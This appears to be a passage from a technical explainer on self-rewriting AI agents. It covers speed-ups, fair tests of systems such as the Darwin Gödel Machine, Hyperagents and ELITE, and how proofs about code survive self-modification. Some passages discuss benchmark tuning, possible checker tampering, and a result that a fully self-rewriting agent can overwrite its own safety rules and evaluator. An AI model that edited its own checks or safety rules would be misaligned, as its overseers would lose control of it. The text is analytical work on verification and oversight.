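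This line answers infinitely many questions using hardly any memory. But adding it changes the agent's text, so the agent will use a lot of memory on questions that begin with the new text. The agent can add another line for those questions, and keep repeating the process. Each rewrite lets it answer more questions within a given memory budget without changing any of its answers. Van Emde Boas shows a similar effect for a more natural problem, deciding whether a certain kind of text pattern fails to match some string.

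A change can also add both speed and capability. Kurt Gödel remarked in 1936 that adding an axiom to a logical theory can make new theorems provable and greatly shorten the proofs of some old ones. Under suitable conditions, no computable function limits how much shorter those proofs can get. With such a limit, one could take any theorem of the extended theory, find its proof there, calculate the maximum length of a proof in the old theory, and search all the old theory's proofs up to that length. This would determine whether the old theory could prove the theorem, which no procedure can do in general.

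### When speed counts as capability

A practical way to judge a speedup is to ask how much extra hardware or time the old version would need to match the new one. This is more useful than knowing that the old program would have given the same answer eventually, because a user can learn very little from that about what the agent can do. If the new version is twice as fast, the old version can match an hour of its work in two hours, so the rewrite saves an hour of computing. If the old version would need a processor $2 \times 10^{21}$ times faster, no available resource can make up the difference, so for anyone who needs a 31-city route this year, the new planner has a capability that the old one lacked.

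Extra speed doesn't help an agent solve a problem if it lacks the memory or information the problem requires. Waiting also limits how much faster an agent can get. An agent that spends a tenth of its time waiting for outside tools can finish its work at most ten times faster, even if its own computation becomes instantaneous.

At some time limits, even a huge speed-up makes no new problems solvable. *Favorite Theorems* describes the gap theorem, which Allan Borodin and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved independently. In one form of the theorem, there is a time limit $t(n)$ such that every problem solvable in time $2^{t(n)}$ is also solvable in time $t(n)$. This is consistent with Cook and Reckhow's result that more time makes more problems solvable, because their result applies only to time limits that a program can work out without exceeding them. The limits in the gap theorem lack this property,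 and so do the running times in Blum's theorem. Ordinary limits such as $n^2$ or $2^n$ have it, so a large enough speed-up at those limits does make more problems solvable.

In 2012, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, in which the same minds run ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds become more capable. If a mind and everything around it speed up equally, the mind has the same thoughts in the same order and gets the same results. If only the mind speeds up, it can think for longer between events and may choose better actions.

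The speed explosion has a simple arithmetic, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the latest processors. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

The calculation that speed becomes infinite after four years assumes that only design work takes time. If making and testing each new processor always took three months, a hundred doublings would take at least 25 years.

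Extra speed alone does not make an improver much better at finding improvements. Suppose the improver searches blindly through all programs up to a certain length. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so a thousandfold faster computer lets it search programs only about ten bits longer, which is little more than one character of program text. A better way of choosing candidates could help far more, but the improver would have to find it first.

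The planner's rewrite does not fit neatly into either of Hutter's categories. The processor runs at the same speed as before, and the planner gives the same answers. A mind that merely ran faster would speed up by the same factor on every task, but the rewritten planner is slower on four cities and about $4 \times 10^{21}$ times faster on 31.

Hutter doubted that intelligence could explode on fixed computing resources. The planner shows that one large gain is possible on fixed hardware, but an explosion would require a series of them. Another improvement of the same size would need another discovery, which may not exist.

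Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the case that Hutter doubted. It assumes that AI has automated AI research and that the amount of computing power never grows. Software here means everything apart from additional computing power, including algorithms, training data and the harness around the model. It improves through the labour of designing better algorithms and the computing power used for experiments. Only the labour grows, in proportion to the quality of the software, so better software speeds up the search for still better software. The disagreement with Hutter is about how much harder each further improvement becomes. Any such model needs an assumed value for this, because it can't be derived from the mathematics of speed-up.

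### Emulating a better program and becoming one

An agent that can interpret any program can benefit from a better program without changing itself, but interpreting takes time. The *emulation penalty* for a program is the time the agent's fastest emulation of it takes, divided by the time the program takes to run directly on the same machine.

An agent that can write and run machine code has a penalty of 1, since it can run the program directly. For an agent that has to use an interpreted high-level language, the penalty might be 10 to 100. A person can work through any program with a pencil and enough paper, but the penalty compared with a computer runs into the billions. The highest penalty over all programs roughly indicates how far the agent is from being able to turn itself into anything its machine could run.

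Suppose the old planner has the new planner's code and emulates it for an hour, with no limit on memory. If the penalty is 100, the hour allows $3.6 \times 10^{10}$ steps of the new method instead of $3.6 \times 10^{12}$. That is enough for 25 cities, compared with 15 using the old method and 31 if the planner replaces its own code with the new code. If the penalty is a billion, the hour allows only 3,600 steps of the new method, enough for six cities. The planner would then do better to keep trying every order, and it could improve on that only by replacing its code.

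Rewriting has a cost too, but the agent pays it once. If the better program takes $T$ steps when run directly, the emulation penalty is $e$ and the rewrite costs $c$ steps, then emulating takes $eT$ steps and rewriting takes $T + c$. The rewrite is quicker when

$$(e - 1)\,T > c.$$

If emulation is 100 times slower and a rewrite takes ten billion steps, or ten seconds, rewriting is faster once $T$ exceeds about 100 million steps. For a single list, the planner should therefore use emulation for up to 18 cities and rewrite itself for 19 or more. If it has many short lists to solve, their steps add up, and a rewrite may still save time.

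Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, generalises this from programs to whole computers. He calls a universal computer additively efficient if it can do the work of any computer in a given collection using the same resources plus a constant amount. The constant may depend on which computer it imitates, but not on the input. Such a machine first builds the other computer and then runs it on the input. Dewey traces the idea to the physicist David Deutsch.

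He proves that two conditions are enough. A whole run must use no more of the resource being measured than the sum of what its parts use, and some machine must be able to build every computer in the collection and pass on the input using a fixed amount of that resource. Time and memory use can meet both conditions, but memory multiplied by time does not, because a long input takes up memory while the machine is still building.

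Dewey also describes a Turing machine with five tape symbols on which this works. A short constructor program reads a coded description of another program, writes that program on the tape, and erases both itself and the description. It then leaves the machine in its starting state at the first symbol of the new program. From then on, the machine behaves exactly as if it had started with that program. The construction never touches the input, however long it is.

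An ordinary computer can do the same for any program that runs on its own processor, but it can't turn the processor into a different kind of machine. Dewey notes that no present-day computer is flexible enough to be additively efficient among all physically possible computers. He argues only that a machine able to build anything people could ever build is plausible, and that it would come close to being additively efficient. An agent that can change only its software still has to emulate any design its hardware doesn't support, and the emulation slows every step.

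## How to test whether a self-rewriting agent has become more capable

A fair test runs the old and new versions of an agent with the same base model and the same budget, and scores them on tasks that were not used during the rewriting. Few published results meet all three conditions. Self-rewriting agents solve more benchmark tasks than the agents they started from, but part of the gain often comes from making more attempts at each task, tuning to the benchmark, or fixing a trivial fault in the starting agent.

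### The test, step by step

The tester first keeps the base model, the tools and the budget per task the same for the old and new versions of the agent. Otherwise, the new version may score higher because it calls a newer model or gets outside answers from a new tool, even if the rewrite did nothing.

The budget matters because an agent can raise its score just by making more attempts. An agent that scores 20 per cent may always solve the same fifth of the tasks, or it may solve each task on a fifth of its attempts. With four attempts per task and a reliable way of picking out a correct answer, the first agent stays at 20 per cent, but the second reaches $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59 per cent. An improver that adds a retry loop to the second agent almost triples its score without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

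The next step is to run both versions on tasks that the improver used neither for ideas nor for choosing among versions. Suppose 80 versions of an agent are equally good and each would solve half of all possible tasks. If the improver tests each one on its own random sample of 50 tasks, the luckiest will score about 67 per cent. On fresh tasks it will fall back to about 50. (Later sections deal with error control over many accepted changes, and with benchmark scores that rise while true performance falls.)

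A tester can distinguish a gain in speed from a gain in capability by running both versions at several compute budgets and plotting score against compute. If the old version matches the new one's score when given four times the compute, the rewrite had the same effect on the score as quadrupling the compute. If the old version's score levels off below the new one's, the rewrite has extended what the agent can do within the budgets tested. The tester should also list which tasks each version solves, since the new version can score higher overall while failing tasks the old one solved. A single failure doesn't show that the old version can't solve a task, because an agent that succeeds one time in five will usually fail on its first attempt.

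A higher score alone doesn't show that *self*-modification helped. Any search that produces 80 variants and keeps the best may find a better agent, even if the program proposing the variants never changes. The tester therefore repeats the search for the same amount of money, using the original program to propose every variant. Comparing the results with a simple baseline, such as a standard algorithm or the original agent in a retry loop, shows whether the search was needed. The tester runs each method several times from start to finish, because a single search can succeed by luck, however many tasks the final test contains.

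*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) provides an example of a matched search. It compares two self-improving systems that start from the same agent and never see the private tests. The two searches took 93 and 96 hours on one benchmark, and 44 and 40 hours on the other.

Finally, the tester runs the new harness with a different base model. The harness may only compensate for quirks of the model it was developed with, in which case the gain disappears when the model changes.

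### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind keeps its base model frozen and rewrites its harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system stores every working version in an archive and repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring.
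2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps the child if it runs and can still edit code.

The parent's weight in the draw is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

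where $\alpha$ is its score and $n$ the number of its working children. A version that scores 50 per cent and already has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless version that scores 20 per cent. Weak versions therefore keep getting chances. The lineage of the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds of self-modification, the agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests fixes to real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The new versions could view a file by line number and replace a single string in it, whereas the original had to rewrite whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best.

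Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from the 50 tasks used during the search, which is why the full system scores higher here than on the whole benchmark.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Rewrites itself, keeps only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
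| Fixed improver, with archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Rewrites itself, always from the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points. A fixed improver with an archive gained 19, and self-modification without the archive gained only three. The last 11 points needed both, and they are the best evidence that letting the improver change was worthwhile. But the full system cost about $22,000 per run, against about $10,000 for the fixed improver, so the two had the same number of rounds but not the same budget. On Polyglot, they differ by five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so at least the full system's result is repeatable.

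The SWE-bench score also fails the condition about unseen tasks. The model that proposes improvements receives the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and their results. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no sign that agents had hard-coded answers, but the system still chose its best agent by its score on the same tasks that were used to generate the proposals.

Running each agent on the benchmark it did not evolve on is a cleaner test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Little of that second agent's gain carried over to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 per cent compared with the starting agent's 20.0.

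Transfer to other base models depends just as much on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | New base model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results fit that reading, but gains of just over one point on Polyglot hardly support it. The harness that evolved with o3-mini on Polyglot seems to have helped mainly o3-mini.

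SWE-bench has since proved to be a poor benchmark. The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed". These faults undermine the 50 per cent score more than the comparison between the two agents, because both agents used the same model and faced the same tests. They could still distort the comparison if the new harness helped the model recall a fix it had seen in training.

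The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain is a higher score after an equal number of search rounds. It is unclear how much of that gain would remain with an equal budget per task, because the evolved agent makes several attempts and none of the comparisons above lets the starting agent do the same. The tasks it newly solves are new for that agent and base model. Its best score on SWE-bench was only comparable to that of a human-designed open-source agent.

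### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that reads a failed task and proposes a change is fixed, and its designers wrote it for coding. The agent can get better at carrying out these proposals because doing so is also a coding task. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, since getting better at poetry would not make it better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into a single program, and the agent may rewrite all of it. The main experiments keep the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents fixed.

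On coding, the extra freedom made little difference. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the original system's. The other two tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which are the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward function for a different goal, raising the robot's torso as high as possible. These are the median test scores over five runs:

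| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed improver, with archive | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Editable improver, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The editable improver's advantage over the fixed improver is statistically significant on both tasks, but its advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not. So the safest conclusion is that an editable improver can make the adaptations a person would otherwise have to make for each new task.

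A starting score of zero can make the gain in capability look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were not in the required format. A program that always printed "accept" in the right format would have scored higher, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to format answers. The starting agent with its output format repaired would have been a better baseline. Comparing the final score with the hand-made solution's 0.630 gives a more realistic idea of the gain.

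The robot results come closest to showing a new kind of solution. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote reward functions that made the robot stand tall. Hyperagents almost always wrote ones that made it jump. Jumping raises the torso higher than standing does, although nothing in the walking task had rewarded it.

To test the improver separately, the experimenters moved it to the new task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured imp@50, the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent the improver produces in 50 rounds, while the improver itself stays unchanged. The original improver scored 0.0, and improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot design scored 0.630. Moving only the improver, without the evolved task-solving code, gave 0.620, whereas moving only the task-solving code gave 0.100, so the ability to improve agents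 had carried over to the new task.

The evolved improvers had acquired a record of scores across versions and a memory of written conclusions. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced. The entry included a proposal to combine them. According to a later entry, an attempted correction had gone too far and produced a reviewer that accepted 94 per cent of papers.

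In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds. Those that had evolved on the earlier tasks reached 0.640 on olympiad grading, compared with 0.610 for those starting from scratch, but the difference was not significant. Together, the two experiments suggest that evolved improvers find good agents sooner but do not end up with much better ones, so the gain is in the speed of improvement. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

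### Improving without benchmark scores

Running every new version on a benchmark accounts for most of the cost of these searches and encourages tuning to the benchmark. The preprint *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that skips this step. ELITE reads its own source code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It discards those that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles, then reads the rest to decide which changes are compatible and writes those into a single new version. In one case, it combined a variant that could read the whole of a command's output with another that reported whether the command had failed.

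Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a version by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are averages of three complete runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
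| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours |

In the SWE-bench Pro column, which covers a harder set of software tasks, the two older systems have an advantage because they used those 60 tasks to guide the search and ELITE did not. Their gains almost disappear on the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had seen. A tester who looked only at SWE-bench Pro would have concluded that all three had become much better programmers.

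Tuning to the benchmark can't fully explain the large gains on SWE-bench Pro, since ELITE gained nearly as much there without access to any results. Perhaps the starting harness had faults that mattered more on those tasks. The contrast was weaker with a second base model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained eight points on Polyglot and ELITE gained 11, though the older systems were run only once each.

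ELITE's clearest advantage is the speed of its search, which took about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time and used about 80 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), compared with 2.9 billion. These figures don't measure how quickly the finished agent works. ELITE's score on the unseen benchmarks also rose with the base model held constant, but the comparison doesn't control for how much computing each agent uses per task.

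In one version of the experiment, Ren and colleagues tested the seven variants on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best. The final SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7 per cent, but scores on the other benchmarks were lower than ELITE's. In another version, they removed the basic checks, and the final agents averaged 59.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the starting agent.

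ELITE also improved an established open-source agent, mini-swe-agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro (from 43 tasks to 50), from 70 to 78 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72 to 78 per cent on Polyglot. ELITE thus still improved a stronger starting agent, though there was less to gain.

### Agents that write proofs

Formal verification offers cleaner test results than ordinary programming, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each answer and no one has to write tests for it. Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026), in *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, worked with two tasks: writing proofs in Lean, and writing programs that a tool called Verus can prove correct. (Whether such an agent can tamper with its checker is a matter for a later section.)

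Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary self-improvement often cycles through adjustments without fixing the cause of a failure. In one example, an agent failed to prove a theorem because it lacked a lemma, an already proved result it could have used. The improver increased the number of lemmas the agent retrieved to 20. This made the text too long for the model, so the improver cut the number to 15, which excluded the necessary lemma again, and then tried 18. The real fault was that the agent ranked the lemmas badly. Of the 134 attempted improvements they examined, 86 were direct repairs of this sort, and only 15 involved any test of what had caused the failure.

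Their method, SO-RSI, watches for failures that come back, for edits that reverse earlier ones, and for results that contradict the improver's prediction. When it finds one, it runs a small experiment to identify the cause before changing the agent, and it remembers the result in later rounds. The comparison gives both methods 24 hours of search and the same limits per task, and uses problems kept out of the search:

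| Method | Lean (48 problems) | Verus (46 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary self-improvement | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| SO-RSI | 71.2% | 59.2% |

On average, SO-RSI solved about 34 of the Lean problems, compared with 24 for ordinary self-improvement and 14 for the starting agent. The standard deviations over three runs were between 1.9 and 5.2 points, smaller than the differences between the methods. Without the small experiments, the Verus score fell by 26.2 points, to about the level of ordinary self-improvement, so having the improver only think about causes didn't help there.

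This is a gain in score at an equal budget, and among the systems described here it comes closest to meeting the conditions of a fair test. The comparison between SO-RSI and ordinary self-improvement is stronger than the one with the starting agent, which generates one answer, repairs it once and stops. Its successors may score higher partly because they use more of the allowed time. The scores also don't show whether the starting agent would have solved the additional problems with many more attempts.

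### Gains that are plainly in efficiency

Some improvements are reported only as gains in speed. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to the software that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve itself runs on. It found a way of dividing up large matrix multiplications that made that part of the software 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

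The matrices are multiplied either way, so the gain is only in speed. The overall saving is small because that part originally took up only about a twentieth of the training time, judging by the two percentages.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a similar task, in which Claude has to make code for training a small AI model run faster. The result is a ratio of running times, so it measures efficiency. Anthropic later found no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. This is compatible with the task result, because research also involves choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

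### When a simple rule does better

The systems above are too complicated for anyone to know the best possible score. Lu built a small experiment in which the best score can be calculated, and a simple rule scored higher than the self-revising program.

A learner has to discover a hidden rule by choosing inputs and asking a teacher for the answers. Each input has $d$ features that are either 0 or 1. The rule returns 1 if an odd number of the features in a certain subset are 1, but the learner doesn't know which features are in that subset. The learner can work out some answers from others. With three features, for example, the answers for 011 and 101 determine the answer for 110, so asking about 110 as well would waste a question.

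*Coverage* is the share of inputs whose answers follow from the replies so far, with common inputs counting for more. Every method in the experiment asks exactly $d$ useful questions and ends with full coverage. They differ only in how quickly coverage grows, which depends on the order of the questions. The self-revising program keeps editing its procedure for choosing questions. Halfway through each run of six episodes, Lu changed which inputs were common. This is the average coverage before the final question's answer, after the change, with $d = 12$:

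| Procedure for choosing questions | Mean coverage |
|---|---|
| Frozen before the change | .0941 |
| Search restarted from scratch | .4548 |
| Self-revised | .4973 |
| Greedy rule | .5322 |

The greedy rule, which uses a sample of current inputs to pick the most useful next question, outperformed the self-revised program. It examined 768 sampled inputs per episode, compared with 49,920 for self-revision, and took 0.50 milliseconds instead of 4.67. A comparison with only the frozen predecessor would have shown just that self-revision increased coverage more than fivefold.

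No other procedure could have beaten it. Suppose the common inputs all lie in a set $H$ described by $m$ independent features, and a share $\rho$ of inputs comes from the full range instead. Each useful question at most doubles the number of feature combinations whose answers are known. After $q$ questions, coverage is therefore at most

$$(1 - \rho)\,2^{\min(q,m) - m} + \rho\,2^{q - d}.$$

The greedy rule reached this limit after every question in all 480 episodes, including runs with $d = 8$ and $d = 12$.

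Before the change, the frozen, self-revised and greedy procedures all had the same coverage, so all three were already at the limit. The self-revising program kept accepting edits because they raised its score on the sampled inputs, but none of them increased its true coverage.

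## What a proof about the old code still covers

A proof about an agent's old code covers the new code only if the proof already allowed for the change, or if someone shows that the two versions behave alike in the respect the proof is about. When the route planner switches from trying every order to filling in a table, its old proof of correctness no longer applies, even though the new planner is also correct. A proof that the operating system blocks all network connections still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the planner works.

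### What a Hoare triple claims

Tony Hoare introduced the usual notation for such proofs in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\},$$

where $C$ is a program text, $P$ is a precondition and $Q$ is a postcondition. It means that if $P$ is true when $C$ starts, then $Q$ is true when $C$ finishes. For example, if x is 4 and the program is "add 1 to x", then x is 5 afterwards.

To prove something about a longer program, one proves a triple for each piece and checks that each piece creates the conditions the next one needs. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. The old planner's invariant is that the stored trip is the shortest tried so far. When the loop ends, the planner has tried every order, so the stored trip is the shortest of all.

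A triple for *partial correctness* guarantees the result only if the program finishes, so a planner that loops forever is partially correct for any specification. *Total correctness* also requires the program to finish.

Ordinary Hoare logic assumes that the program text doesn't change during a run. In the two-line program from the first section, line 2 rewrites line 1 from "add 1 to x" to "add 2 to x". Someone who applies the triple for "add 1 to x" on every pass will conclude that x goes 1, 2, 3, 4, when it goes 1, 3, 5, 7. The triple is still true, but the instruction it describes is no longer in the program after the first pass.

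### Four cases

A proof that an agent's code has some property no longer covers the agent once different code starts running. If the agent edits its file on disk, the proof still covers the running copy until the restart. The new version may well have the same property, but nobody has proved it.

Much of the old proof can often be reused. If the planner's routine for adding up distances hasn't changed, its triple still applies, provided the new code satisfies the precondition when it calls the routine. Adding code elsewhere doesn't invalidate the triple either. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) proves that if the machine instructions $c$ are enough to get from $P$ to $Q$, then so are $c$ and any additional instructions $e$.

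A proof that the old and new code behave alike carries over a property of the old code only if that property depends entirely on the behaviour compared. For example, two trip planners can return identical trips while one of them also sends the list of cities to a stranger. A proof that their answers match carries over correctness, but not privacy or running time.

**The whole system.** A proof can treat the rewriting as part of the program. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a simple formal setting for this. Each version of the system has a number $x$, and a computable rule $\Phi$ turns it into the number of the next version, so that $x_{t+1} = \Phi(x_t)$. To prove that every version has a property $P$, one looks for a property $I$ that satisfies three conditions:

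$$I(x_0), \qquad I(x) \Rightarrow I(\Phi(x)), \qquad I(x) \Rightarrow P(x).$$

The starting version has $I$, every rewrite preserves it, and anything with $I$ also has $P$. Often $P$ itself can't serve as $I$. Suppose $P$ is "the text contains no network command" and the agent sometimes copies routines from a library. Even if the current text has no network command, the next version may have one if the library does. A suitable $I$ would add that the library has no network commands, that the agent can't change the library, and that it gets new code only from there.

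In this setting, the next version depends only on the current one. A real agent's next version also depends on test results and on what a language model writes, so the second condition has to hold for every reply the model could give.

Proving something about each version separately isn't enough to establish a property of the whole run. Suppose every version of a route planner would answer within an hour if left alone, but each one replaces itself after 50 minutes with another that starts again. The user never gets a route, even though every version meets its time limit.

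**An unchanged outer component.** A proof about a fixed component still holds however the agent inside it changes, but it covers only the properties the component enforces. *Cerise* is a method for proofs of this kind on a capability machine, a computer that lets code use a region of memory only if the code holds an unforgeable token for it. With this method, the prover can reason directly about code they have read, and can cover unknown code using only the limits the machine places on any program.

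*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), a preprint, applies the same division to AI agents that prove theorems. The agents may rewrite their prompts, tools and search procedures, but not the runtime that checks their proofs with Lean. An agent whose new code is valid may attempt the theorems, and a theorem counts as solved only if the runtime accepts the proof. If the runtime is sound, every theorem counted as solved has a correct proof, whatever the agent has rewritten, but there is no assurance that the agent will solve any.

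The agent must be unable to write to the outer component. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* shows in a corollary that if an agent can rewrite every part of its source, some possible sequence of changes can rewrite any given region meant to hold a safety rule. An evaluator inside the same source doesn't help, since another sequence of changes can rewrite the evaluator.

### The planner's three claims

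Suppose someone has proved that the old planner returns a shortest trip, answers within an hour for lists of up to 15 cities, and never opens a network connection. All three properties may still hold after the rewrite, but proving them for the new code takes different amounts of additional work.

| Claim | Does the old proof survive? | What must be proved again |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a shortest trip | No | The new algorithm is correct, or its trips are as short as the old ones |
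| Answers within an hour, up to 15 cities | No | The new step count and memory use |
| Never opens a network connection | Yes, if an outer component blocks connections | Nothing in that case; otherwise, the claim about the new code |

The old proof that the trip is shortest relied on the invariant about trips tried so far. That invariant no longer applies because the new planner doesn't try whole trips one after another. The new proof instead uses the invariant that every completed entry in the table is correct. This holds because a shortest route to the last city must contain a shortest route to the city before it, so correct entries for small sets of cities lead to correct entries for larger ones.

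The alternative is to compare the two planners. Because of possible ties, their answers need not be identical. It is enough to show that for every list $L$, the new planner returns a valid round trip with

$$\text{length}(\text{new}(L)) = \text{length}(\text{old}(L)).$$

Once we have shown that the table method matches a search through every order, the old proof implies that it finds the shortest trip. The comparison saves little work here, because proving the match is almost the same as proving directly that the table method finds the shortest trip. It would save a lot of work if the planner had only tidied up its loop, or if the old proof were hundreds of pages long.

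Comparing trip lengths can't support the claim about time. With 15 cities and a billion steps a second, the old planner takes about 22 minutes, and by the same rough count the new one takes less than a hundredth of a second. The new claim would be easy to prove, but it needs a precondition that the old one did not, which is that the device has enough memory for the new planner's table. For 15 cities, the table takes nearly half a million words. On a device with less memory than that, the new planner would fail, while the old one would answer within the hour. A reviewer who checks only that the postcondition is unchanged will miss the new precondition.

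Whether the network claim needs a new proof after the rewrite depends most on how it was first proved. If the proof was a search of the old planner's code for network commands, plus an argument that the planner could not acquire any, both have to be redone for the new code. If the planner runs in a sandbox that refuses every connection, and the proof is about the sandbox, the proof still applies.

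An outer component can help with the other two claims, but not as much. It can quickly check that a route visits every city once and returns to the start, but it has no similarly quick way to check that no shorter route exists. It can stop the planner after an hour, but that doesn't guarantee an answer. To guarantee one for 15 cities, it could run the new planner for the first 35 minutes and, if it has found no valid route by then, run a copy of the old planner for the remaining 25. The user would then always get a valid route in time, though a route from an unproved new planner might not be the shortest.

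### Treating code as data

When neither a comparison nor a sandbox is enough, the proof has to cover the changes the program makes to its own code. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a logic for self-modifying machine code that doesn't require the code to stay fixed. It treats the program's instructions as data in memory, so a precondition can include what is written at each address.

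The two-line program shows how this works. Each time the program is about to run line 1, one of two things is true:

- Line 1 contains "add 1 to x", and x is 0.
- Line 1 contains "add 2 to x", and x is odd.

The program starts in the first situation. Line 1 sets x to 1, and line 2 then changes the text, which puts the program in the second situation. From there, line 1 adds 2 to x, which keeps x odd, and line 2 writes the same text again. So x is odd after every run of line 1. This proof covers the whole system, and its invariant describes the code and the data together.

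Such invariants would become unmanageable without a way to ignore irrelevant memory. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg therefore built on separation logic, which lets a proof describe only the memory that a piece of code uses. Its *frame rule* turns $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ into $\{P * R\}\,C\,\{Q * R\}$, where $*$ means that the two statements are about separate parts of memory. If $R$ is the statement that a second routine is in place elsewhere in memory, then running $C$ leaves that routine in place. A change to line 1 affects only the parts of the proof that mention line 1.

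According to Myreen, their logic describes a program as a collection of code blocks that may overlap and need not all be in memory at once. The proof must show that whenever execution reaches an address, one of the blocks allowed there is present. They formalised the logic in the proof assistant Coq and verified many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors, some of which generate code as they run.

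The results establish only partial correctness, so a verified program might never finish. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, also point out that the user has to supply the invariants by hand.

The logic also leaves out the instruction cache, a small store in which a processor keeps copies of instructions. If a program overwrites an instruction in memory, the processor may keep running the old copy from the cache. A proof that considers only memory would then describe a different program from the one running. Myreen's model allows the cache to be out of date. It defines "code" as data that is safe to execute, meaning that any copy in the cache is accurate. Intel's manual is vague about what makes new code safe to run, so Myreen assumes as little as possible, namely that only a jump to an address held in a register clears the cache.

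Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time compiler, a program that translates another program into machine code and immediately runs the result. The input language has eight instructions, including subtract, swap and jump. One version translates the whole program before running it. The other translates each part when execution first reaches it, and rewrites code it has already produced.

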